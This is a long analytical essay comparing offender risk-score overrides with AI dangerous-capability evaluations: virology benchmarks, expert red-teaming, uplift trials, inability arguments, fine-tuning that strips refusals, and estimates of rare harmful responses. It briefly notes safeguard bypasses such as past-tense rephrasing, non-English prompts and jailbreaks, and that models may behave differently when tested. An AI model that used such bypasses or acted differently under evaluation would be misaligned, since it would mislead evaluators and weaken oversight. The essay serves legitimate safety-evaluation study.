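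Duwe helped develop the MnSOST-3, and Wormith, who worked on both Canadian studies, received royalties from the LS/CMI, so neither is entirely neutral. Validation studies by a tool's own designers tend to report much better results than independent ones. But the override is an official feature of the LS/CMI, so the Canadian findings count against part of Wormith's own product.

A few results are less unfavorable to overrides. In a study of young offenders in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues describe, staff overrode 7% of the scores, and the drop in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Frechette and Lussier cite one early Canadian study in which overrides improved prediction, though only 19 people in it had their scores overridden. Overrides also tend to be concentrated among scores within a point or so of the next risk level. Those changes probably do little harm, because people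 just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same risk.

### The reasons officers give

The federal officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing, and a supervisor had to approve it. The most common reason was drug or alcohol abuse (25% of cases), followed by mental health problems (14%), then failure to comply with supervision and a history or tendency of violence (12% each). Another 10% cited the person's criminal history. The score already counts substance abuse and criminal history, so an officer who raises someone's risk level because of drug use counts it twice. Drug use does raise the risk of reoffending, so a supervisor who finds the reason sensible will approve the override.

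Wormith and colleagues found that assessors also based overrides partly on characteristics unrelated to reoffending. An assessor may be tempted to override a score because the last offence was serious. Rape is far worse than burglary, but a man who has committed a rape may be less likely to be arrested again than a habitual burglar.

Officers may also override a score for reasons other than accuracy. An officer can accept that a man has a 7% chance of rearrest and still want to see him every week, because missing a sexual assault would be much worse than some unnecessary meetings. In their study of 15,744 people in Quebec, Frechette and Lussier conclude that overrides reflect a perceived gap between the risk a score predicts and how a case needs to be managed. If the officer's aim is caution, a lower AUC doesn't show that the override was a mistake.

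Federal officers overrode scores to move 17,001 people into the highest level of supervision, which made that level about three-quarters larger. These people were rearrested less than half as often as comparable people whose scores had put them there, and supervising them left officers less time for the others. An agency that wants to be careful with sexual offenders can record the risk level from the score, set the intensity of supervision separately and write down why the two differ.

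### Adjusting with a second instrument

The most encouraging results come from officers who adjusted a score with a second structured instrument. *Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision* describes a project in which officers scored men on Static-99, which uses unchanging facts, and on STABLE-2007, which covers dynamic risk factors such as impulsiveness. The combined scores had an AUC of 0.76 for sexual reoffending and predicted it better than Static-99 alone. Among officers whom the researchers classed as "conscientious", the AUC was 0.84. These officers may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this figure may overstate the method's accuracy, but it suggests that careful scoring matters a great deal.

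This kind of adjustment avoids the usual faults of an override. STABLE-2007 adds information that Static-99 lacks, so officers double-count less of the evidence. They use the same list of factors for every man, and researchers have checked the ratings against later offences. Officers use judgement to rate each factor, but the instrument fixes how much each rating counts, so the result is closer to a longer formula than to an override.

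Duwe and Rocque suggest that agencies limit both the kinds of case in which staff may override a score and how far they may change it. Limiting the kinds of case makes sense, because a short list of permitted facts, such as a disabling illness, would keep overrides rare and make them easier to check. A limit on the size of the change is harder to defend, because some facts justify a large one. If a man who scored "very high" is now paralysed, moving him down only to "high" makes no sense. Such a limit would have prevented the worst of the federal overrides, in which officers moved 90% of low-scoring sexual offenders up by three levels, but a list of permitted facts could have done that too.

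Agencies also need to track reoffending among the people whose scores staff override. If these people reoffend at the rate of the level staff moved them to, staff had information that the score didn't include. If their rate still matches their original level, staff should stop overriding. Checking this takes a few years and a large caseload, and AI developers who depart from a test result have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

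### Overrides outside the norm group

An override is easier to justify when the score was built on a different population, because the score may then be no more accurate than judgement. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found unaided judgement consistently the least accurate method, but they still accept it for people outside the sampling frame of every existing scale, such as adolescent girls who have committed sexual offences.

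A fact can also be rare in the norm group and common in the new population. Old age was such a fact for the original Static-99, which overstated older men's risk, so an evaluator would have been right to lower the risk level of a 68-year-old man. The override met Meehl's conditions because age is easy to establish and its effect on offending was well known from other research. But the same reasoning applied to every 68-year-old man. Once an expert can state the fact and the size of its effect, the agency should write the correction into the scoring rules so that it applies equally to all such men, however sympathetic their evaluators are.

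Suspicion that a score doesn't fit a group is a much weaker basis for overriding it. Officers suspected that the LS/CMI didn't fit sexual offenders, and their changes made its predictions worse. Cohen and colleagues also describe a later study by Wormith and others that compared 1,692 Indigenous people with 24,758 non-Indigenous people in Canada. Overrides significantly reduced the accuracy of the LS/CMI in both groups, so they did not correct whatever the tool gets wrong about Indigenous people.

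An expert who wants to correct a score for an unfamiliar group needs evidence of whether it is too high or too low. Nobody had such evidence in Ewert's case. Doubt about the tools was a good reason to give the scores less weight in decisions about him, but not to raise or lower his risk level.

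## What AI evaluations measure, and on whom

A parole board that uses Static-99R scores a man and then makes a decision about him. AI developers score a model, but the harm they want to predict would come from some of its users. The outcome therefore depends on facts about those users that no test of the model alone can measure. The concepts behind risk scores still help with AI evaluations, partly because they show what the evaluations leave out.

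### Risk scores and AI evaluations compared

| | Reoffending score | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what gets the score | A released man | An AI model |
| Who would cause the harm | The same man | Some of the model's users |
| What gives the score its meaning | Reoffending rates in a norm group | Usually the scores of human experts on the same test |
| Number of cases | Thousands of men | A few new models a year from each developer |
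| Time available for follow-up | Five years or more | Months, until a newer model replaces it |

The closest equivalent to a norm group is the human experts who have taken the same test. Their scores can be used to rank a model, much as a percentile ranks a prisoner, but not to estimate an expected rate of misuse. For example, the fact that a model outperforms 94% of virologists can't be converted into a probability that it will help someone make a weapon.

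AI evaluations have no working equivalent of discrimination or calibration yet. To calculate an AUC, researchers would need some models that people had used to cause the harm in question and others that they had not, with similar users in both groups. To check calibration, they would need a predicted rate of misuse. Base rates matter here too, because very few users will ever try to build a weapon. Even a perfect measure of what a model can do would therefore be almost no help in predicting what a given user will do with it.

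Models are also replaced too quickly for the follow-up studies that made risk scores testable. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic alone evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A five-year study of any of them would end long after most users had switched to other models.

Unlike a prisoner, who cannot change his past record, a threat actor can adapt by trying several models, combining their answers, or waiting for a better one. His chances of success depend on the best model he can get, which may not be the one a developer is evaluating. If a high score leads developers to add strong safeguards, the most capable model may also be one of the least misused.

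### Baseline experts, trial participants and threat actors

Evaluations involve three groups of people who have little in common. Experts set the human baseline by answering questions in their own field. Trial participants are whoever researchers could recruit, typically students or scientists with no background in weapons. The developer wants to forecast the behaviour of the third group, threat actors, but nobody can recruit a sample of them.

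Developers therefore have to imagine the threat actor, and many do so vaguely. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", while Microsoft's distinguishes people with a relevant PhD from people with a general scientific education. Magic's policy on cyberattacks gives the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe a threat actor.

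James Zhang proposes that, before running an evaluation, developers specify the actor's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. This seems right, since without such a description nobody can say whether the participants in a trial were a good stand-in for that actor. But it would not solve the sampling problem, because a developer who has described an experienced virologist with two helpers and a year to spare still cannot find out how many such people want to cause a pandemic.

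### The Virology Capabilities Test

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are the cheapest kind of evidence. One of the most widely used in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from the pandemic-prevention group SecureBio, describes how the group built the test. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems they had encountered in the laboratory. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

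Virologists answered questions chosen to match their specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025. It outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered.

The experts' score looks low partly because of how the questions are marked. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies all the correct ones. Suppose every question had five statements and a person judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That person would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right. Someone who judged 85% of the statements correctly would get 44% of the questions right. The doubling from 22.1% to 43.8% could therefore reflect a much smaller advantage on each statement.

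The conditions were also harder than ordinary work. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could search the internet but not ask colleagues. According to SecureBio's own account, virologists normally take pictures of a failed experiment to several colleagues and ask for advice. The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, so a high score shows that a model is good at finding what experts agree on. That is valuable in a laboratory, but nobody tested whether the model's advice would have fixed the experiment.

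Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the model, which OpenAI released in June to a limited group of organisations. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Mythos 5 in the Mythos 5.1 system card, a document that reports a new model's test results.

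These small differences are not a reliable way to rank recent models. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because developers sometimes report the same benchmark in different ways, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). SecureBio now runs every model through one standard procedure and publishes the results, which removes that problem.

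The expert baseline also no longer helps developers decide which leading models need stronger safeguards, because all of them pass it. Anthropic still counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that public models did so many months before anyone had a test that could show it. Other benchmarks have the same problem, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

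The VCT covers standard methods that virologists use every day for legitimate research, and SecureBio left out some material it considered too hazardous, so the test doesn't measure danger directly either. Each question also gives the model a clear description of the problem, written by someone who knew which details mattered. A beginner might not notice a problem, or might describe it badly.

### Experts who play the attacker

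In expert red-teaming, specialists try to obtain dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology, immunology and biosecurity. The experts used a version of the model without its usual refusals and worked through developing a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. They rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those a world-leading expert might provide.

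The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that would save an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic had decided to take the model's ability to help create novel weapons seriously if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top rating.

This method resembles structured professional judgement, because experts follow a common guide but make the final rating themselves. Researchers have compared such judgements about offenders with later crimes, but they have no outcomes against which to check a red-teamer's rating of 2. They can only check whether experts agree, and sometimes they do not. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, the choice of experts could easily change the conclusion.

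Several red-teamers who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. This objection is serious because a virologist asking about aerosol physics may feel greatly helped by an answer that a physicist would reject, and a rating based on that feeling would overstate the help.

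### Uplift on computer-based tasks

Uplift trials avoid this reliance on impressions by comparing people who use a model with similar people who do not. They take more time and money than benchmarks, and for a while few companies ran them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial asked groups of 8 to 10 people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

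Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most completed a single programming or multi-step task. The study used eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the later part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

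Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline.

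The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices failed to get or use the models' better answers, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or trusted their own judgement instead. Someone more skilled at using the models might have scored much higher.

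Models made no clear difference on only one set of tasks, a long virology design exercise in which novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the underlying method, and they suspect this removed the hardest part of the work. If so, uplift depends on what the comparison group already has, and a threat actor who has found the right paper would gain less from a model than one who has not.

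### The Active Site laboratory trial

Laboratory work requires physical skills, such as steady hands and sterile technique, that answering questions about biology does not. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far to find out whether models help with this physical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Of these participants, 81% were undergraduates and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

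The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants first received four hours of training in using AI models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without protocols or technical instruction, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used models.

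The five tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. After practising with a pipette, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a type of virus common in gene therapy. The final task was to measure RNA. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three middle tasks, which form the core of the process.

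Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them or raising it to more than two and a half times as much.

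The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. After seeing how few people had finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

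The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and people with models were ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets an early start on a task is also counted at each later step. One real advantage at the beginning could therefore put people with models ahead at many of the steps that follow.

### What the trial could not rule out

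Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would finish the core sequence, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes than occurred. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore good evidence against the large effect that the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling.

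The pooled estimate makes effects above about 2.6-fold unlikely, but only for this kind of beginner using these models on a typical task. By September 2026 Anthropic was testing models several generations newer than those in the trial. Participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only near the end of the trial, so they did most of the work with even older models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

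On some of the six attributes that James Zhang lists, the trial's participants had advantages over a real threat actor. They got a working laboratory and materials, which a threat actor would have to acquire without attracting attention, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. On other attributes they were at a disadvantage, because they could not ask a person for help, study at home or continue beyond eight weeks, and they had no strong motive to succeed. A real group might include someone with laboratory training and keep trying for a year. The trial offers no way to tell whether the advantages or the disadvantages would matter more.

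A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also tested complete beginners. It distinguishes uplift in laboratory work from uplift in knowledge, but it was a pilot with too few participants to produce statistically significant results. So the evidence about beginners doing laboratory work comes largely from the Active Site trial.

### PhD biologists and written plans

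Anthropic has tested people with much more training, though only on written work. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, it asked PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Each had 16 hours of working time. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
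| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six who had only the internet. But their best protocol still contained two critical failures, and Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

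The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 is the better model. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete the task, while the later groups had three. This or differences between the participants could explain the result. If such factors can outweigh the improvement from one model to the next, a difference of one or two failures between models is hard to interpret.

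The small sample also limits how reassuring it is that no participant wrote a workable protocol. If 20% of such biologists could write one with the model's help, there would still be a 7% chance of finding none among 12 participants. Another limitation is that written plans stay fixed, whereas someone in a laboratory can discover a mistake and try again. However, Anthropic points out that experts would find even a perfect protocol for this kind of virus difficult to carry out.

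In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan the creation of a catastrophic biological agent. Expert graders judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. Specialists who red-teamed the same model consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios with it. These specialists knew the field and had chosen their own problems, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the user's expertise affected the outcome more than the model did.

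Anthropic examined this question again for Mythos 5.1, using a defensive task. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. No group worked without the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift. It does suggest that a trained biologist with a recent model and a skilled operator can get close to a specialist, at least when writing a plan.

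### Two opposite errors

In the two main studies of novices, which used many of the same models, accuracy on computer-based tasks rose about three and a half times, but completion of the laboratory sequence did not rise. Someone who relied on the VCT or the computer-based study would probably overestimate what a beginner with a model can do in the laboratory.

The records of the Active Site trial suggest why. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, which a novice had little chance of noticing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text cannot. People who used the models more were not more successful in the cell task either.

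Novice trials can understate the risk from trained people, who can notice the errors that defeat a beginner. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. A team of scientifically trained Anthropic staff also found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. After assessing GPT-5.5, SecureBio concluded that the model's refusals would probably limit its help to novices, but that experienced actors might still benefit from its advice on where to direct their research.

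A model that multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor can still raise a trained person's chance by many more percentage points than a beginner's. Suppose it triples everyone's odds of completing some dangerous task. A beginner's chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, while a trained biologist's rises from 20% to 43%. Researchers who tested only beginners would see almost no successes with or without the model, and might conclude, correctly for beginners, that it made little practical difference.

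Whether trained people gain as much in relative terms is uncertain. They already know much of what they could learn from a model, and some of the red-teamers thought the model helped them most where they knew least. The Active Site researchers found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of experience.

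A trial in which trained biologists did laboratory work with and without a current model would address this much more directly. It would be expensive, and participants would have to work on a harmless substitute for the real task. Anthropic says it is supporting longer-term studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic's protocol trials had no more than 12 people in each group, so larger groups would make the results for trained participants easier to interpret.

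## From a low test score to low risk in another setting

When a model does badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer usually wants to conclude that nobody will be able to use it for that kind of harm after release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how AI companies reach this conclusion in their safety plans. Evaluators work out how someone could cause harm with the model, design proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the dangerous activity) and try to get the model to complete them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or deals with the risk first. If it fails, the developer assumes that the model lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

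The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

- The evaluators drew out everything that a threat actor could get from the model.
- Nobody can cause the harm without being able to do the tested task.
- The people in the test were at least as capable as the threat actors.
- Threat actors will use the model in conditions like those of the test.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of AI systems, calls this an inability argument. Its version requires that the model be too weak to cause the harm even if the developer published it with no restrictions and people modified it.

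The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and outcomes after it. Tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real tasks are messier. They can also miss dangers, and the report warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help beginners make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. They could no longer use the inability argument for those models in biology. Developers still need it for weaker models, and for capability thresholds that their strongest models have not reached.

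### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a test only because the evaluators gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that tests establish lower bounds on ability, by showing what a model can do, and never upper bounds. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave it a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

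Tests of newer models have the same problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of records of what AI agents did during tests. Adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%, and some tests counted a refusal as a lack of ability. A scoring bug in one benchmark led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found overestimates, such as when cyber agents looked up the answers in online blogs. Neither kind of error is visible in a final score, so someone has to read the records to find them.

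The best support for the premise is that evaluators can have advantages most threat actors lack. They can use a version of the model without refusals and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if evaluators are better than threat actors at finding dangerous abilities, but they think it extremely likely that the 2024 evaluations fell short.

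An evaluation team's failure to find a dangerous ability is more reassuring if the team was likely to find it had it existed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a team that would find it 80% of the time tries and fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26%. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test does not prove the ability is absent, but a release decision needs only a low probability that it exists, which a determined team's failure can establish. However, nobody has measured how often evaluation teams miss an ability that is there.

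### Unavoidable tasks and capable testers

A proxy task supports the argument only if success at it is necessary for the harm. Some tasks plausibly meet this condition. For example, a person who cannot keep cells alive in a well-equipped laboratory is unlikely to complete a longer project that depends on doing so. In cyber security, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) derives each proxy task from a specific account of how an attack would proceed. The developer must then show that the model does not let an attacker perform the task as well as one from a more skilled tier.

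The objection is that a threat actor needs only one route that the evaluators overlooked. If a model cannot find new software flaws, that hardly matters to a criminal who gets in with a stolen password. A laboratory step that defeats a beginner does not stop a group that can pay someone else to do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Evaluators who have not listed the routes have no good grounds for calling any task unavoidable.

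Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a state with its own specialists. Such a state may have no use for a model weaker than its own staff, unless the model lets it automate attacks on a scale that staff could not manage. In trials that recruit only beginners, the testers are even further from matching a state's specialists.

Even if the testers matched the threat actors exactly, the test conditions could still differ from those of real misuse. Some of these differences make a test overstate risk, and others make it understate risk. Models may also behave differently when tested.

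### More tools and longer runs

Tests need limits on time and cost. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which measures how well agents attack practice networks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application and 500 for moving through the network behind it, and limits each task to two hours. These limits make comparisons between models fair, but a criminal can let an agent run for a week.

A test that limits how much text an agent can process can considerably underestimate the agent's ability, even when the limit seems generous. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which the performance of cyber agents rose by a roughly constant amount each time this limit was multiplied by the same factor, across several orders of magnitude. If a tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time at the test's limit would succeed 40% of the time at a hundred times that limit.

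Attackers can also improve the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one high-end AI chip, or the equivalent, and no outside help. That raised an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level. A 40% relative gain would take a score from 50% to 70%. Trial and error suits cyberattacks better than biology because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked, while a biology experiment can take weeks.

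Because tests limit tools and time, they usually understate what a patient attacker could do. But their targets can also be too simple. OpenAI's researchers say their practice networks are less complex than real company systems, so a success there may overstate the danger.

### Weights that anyone can modify

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and retrain it. A test of the released version can then be badly misleading. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

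The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology questions and on searching the web. On one written test about biological threats, the retrained version beat the human experts, while the ordinary version scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the zero did not measure the model's ability.

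The retrained model still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 model on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

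This is the inability argument at its best, because the evaluators tested the model in the form a threat actor might use. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models that they had not retrained, which made the increase in danger look larger than it probably was. But the result reflects the training methods of 2025, and people will still have the weights when better methods exist. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall published weights or make users install a fix. They add that many releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can together raise the risk a lot.

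Outsiders could retrain a closed model if they stole its weights. So a developer who argues that a model is safe because outsiders cannot retrain it is also relying on the security of its own computers. Barnett and Thiergart think determined states could steal the weights of leading models.

### Different safeguards and languages

When a model stays on the developer's servers, testing it with its refusals removed overstates what most people can get from the public version. Testing the public version instead understates what someone who gets around the safeguards can do. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. Safeguards also differ between products built on the same model, so a test of the developer's own chatbot may not apply to another firm's app.

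Language affects both safeguards and ability. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent the same 75 harmful requests in six languages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Of those 35 replies, 24 were to the third of the requests (25 of 75) that included some background context.

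The study is small, and software did both the translating and the grading. Its significance test also treats the 375 attempts as independent, although they are translations of the same 75 requests, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.0013 suggests. Larger joint testing in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Britain, suggests a smaller effect in the same direction. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that in these tests safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and that protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

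Gaikwad left out another 25 requests, for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, because they showed the opposite problem. The model reproduced the text in English, but its Yoruba was too poor to do the same. An English test may therefore overstate both how well the safeguards work in Yoruba and how useful the model would be to someone who gets past them. A threat actor who speaks several languages can pick the one that works best, so an average across languages would understate what that person can get.

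### Improvements after release

A test result describes a model on the day of the test. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from further training after the main run and from extra computing power during use. Users can supply some of this themselves. For example, people discovered only after GPT-3's release that getting the model to reason step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks.

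This makes tests understate the danger more as time passes. A developer can retest a model it hosts and tighten the safeguards, so a low score can justify a release for at least some months. It can't tighten the safeguards on copies of open weights that other people hold, so a low score would justify releasing them only if it held for as long as anyone kept a copy.

Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes testing how well evaluators cope with such changes by giving them one set of results and asking them to forecast the results of evaluations they have not run, for instance with web search added. Evaluators who do no better than chance on the second set probably can't forecast behaviour in the real world either. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage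 evaluators to exaggerate. The proposal is sensible and fairly cheap, but it tests only the changes that the organisers think of and does not cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Rare responses in a billion queries

A deployment is also far larger than any test. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests that evaluators send it. If its true rate of harmful responses is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. In general, when a test finds no harmful responses, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

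| Trials with no harmful response | Highest plausible rate | Harmful responses in a billion such requests at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

OpenAI gives the same figure for the third row in an alignment blog post about re-running roughly 100,000 public conversations with its models. A response that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials, but we should expect it 1,000 times in a billion queries. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million trials with no harmful responses.

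The arithmetic applies only when the trials resemble the queries in the deployment. Evaluators usually choose difficult requests, so the rate among ordinary users may be far lower than the table allows. The rate may be higher among people trying to defeat the safeguards. Also, 1,000 harmful responses are not the same as 1,000 attacks, because most of the people who receive them may not want to hurt anyone. However, a single response to someone who does could be enough to cause the worst harms.

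### Forecasting rare responses from a small sample

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of queries by measuring how likely each one is to produce a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Queries with high elicitation probabilities account for much of the danger, and a larger deployment will include some with higher probabilities than any in the test.

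Their method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample and extends the trend. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, they assume that for large n

−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

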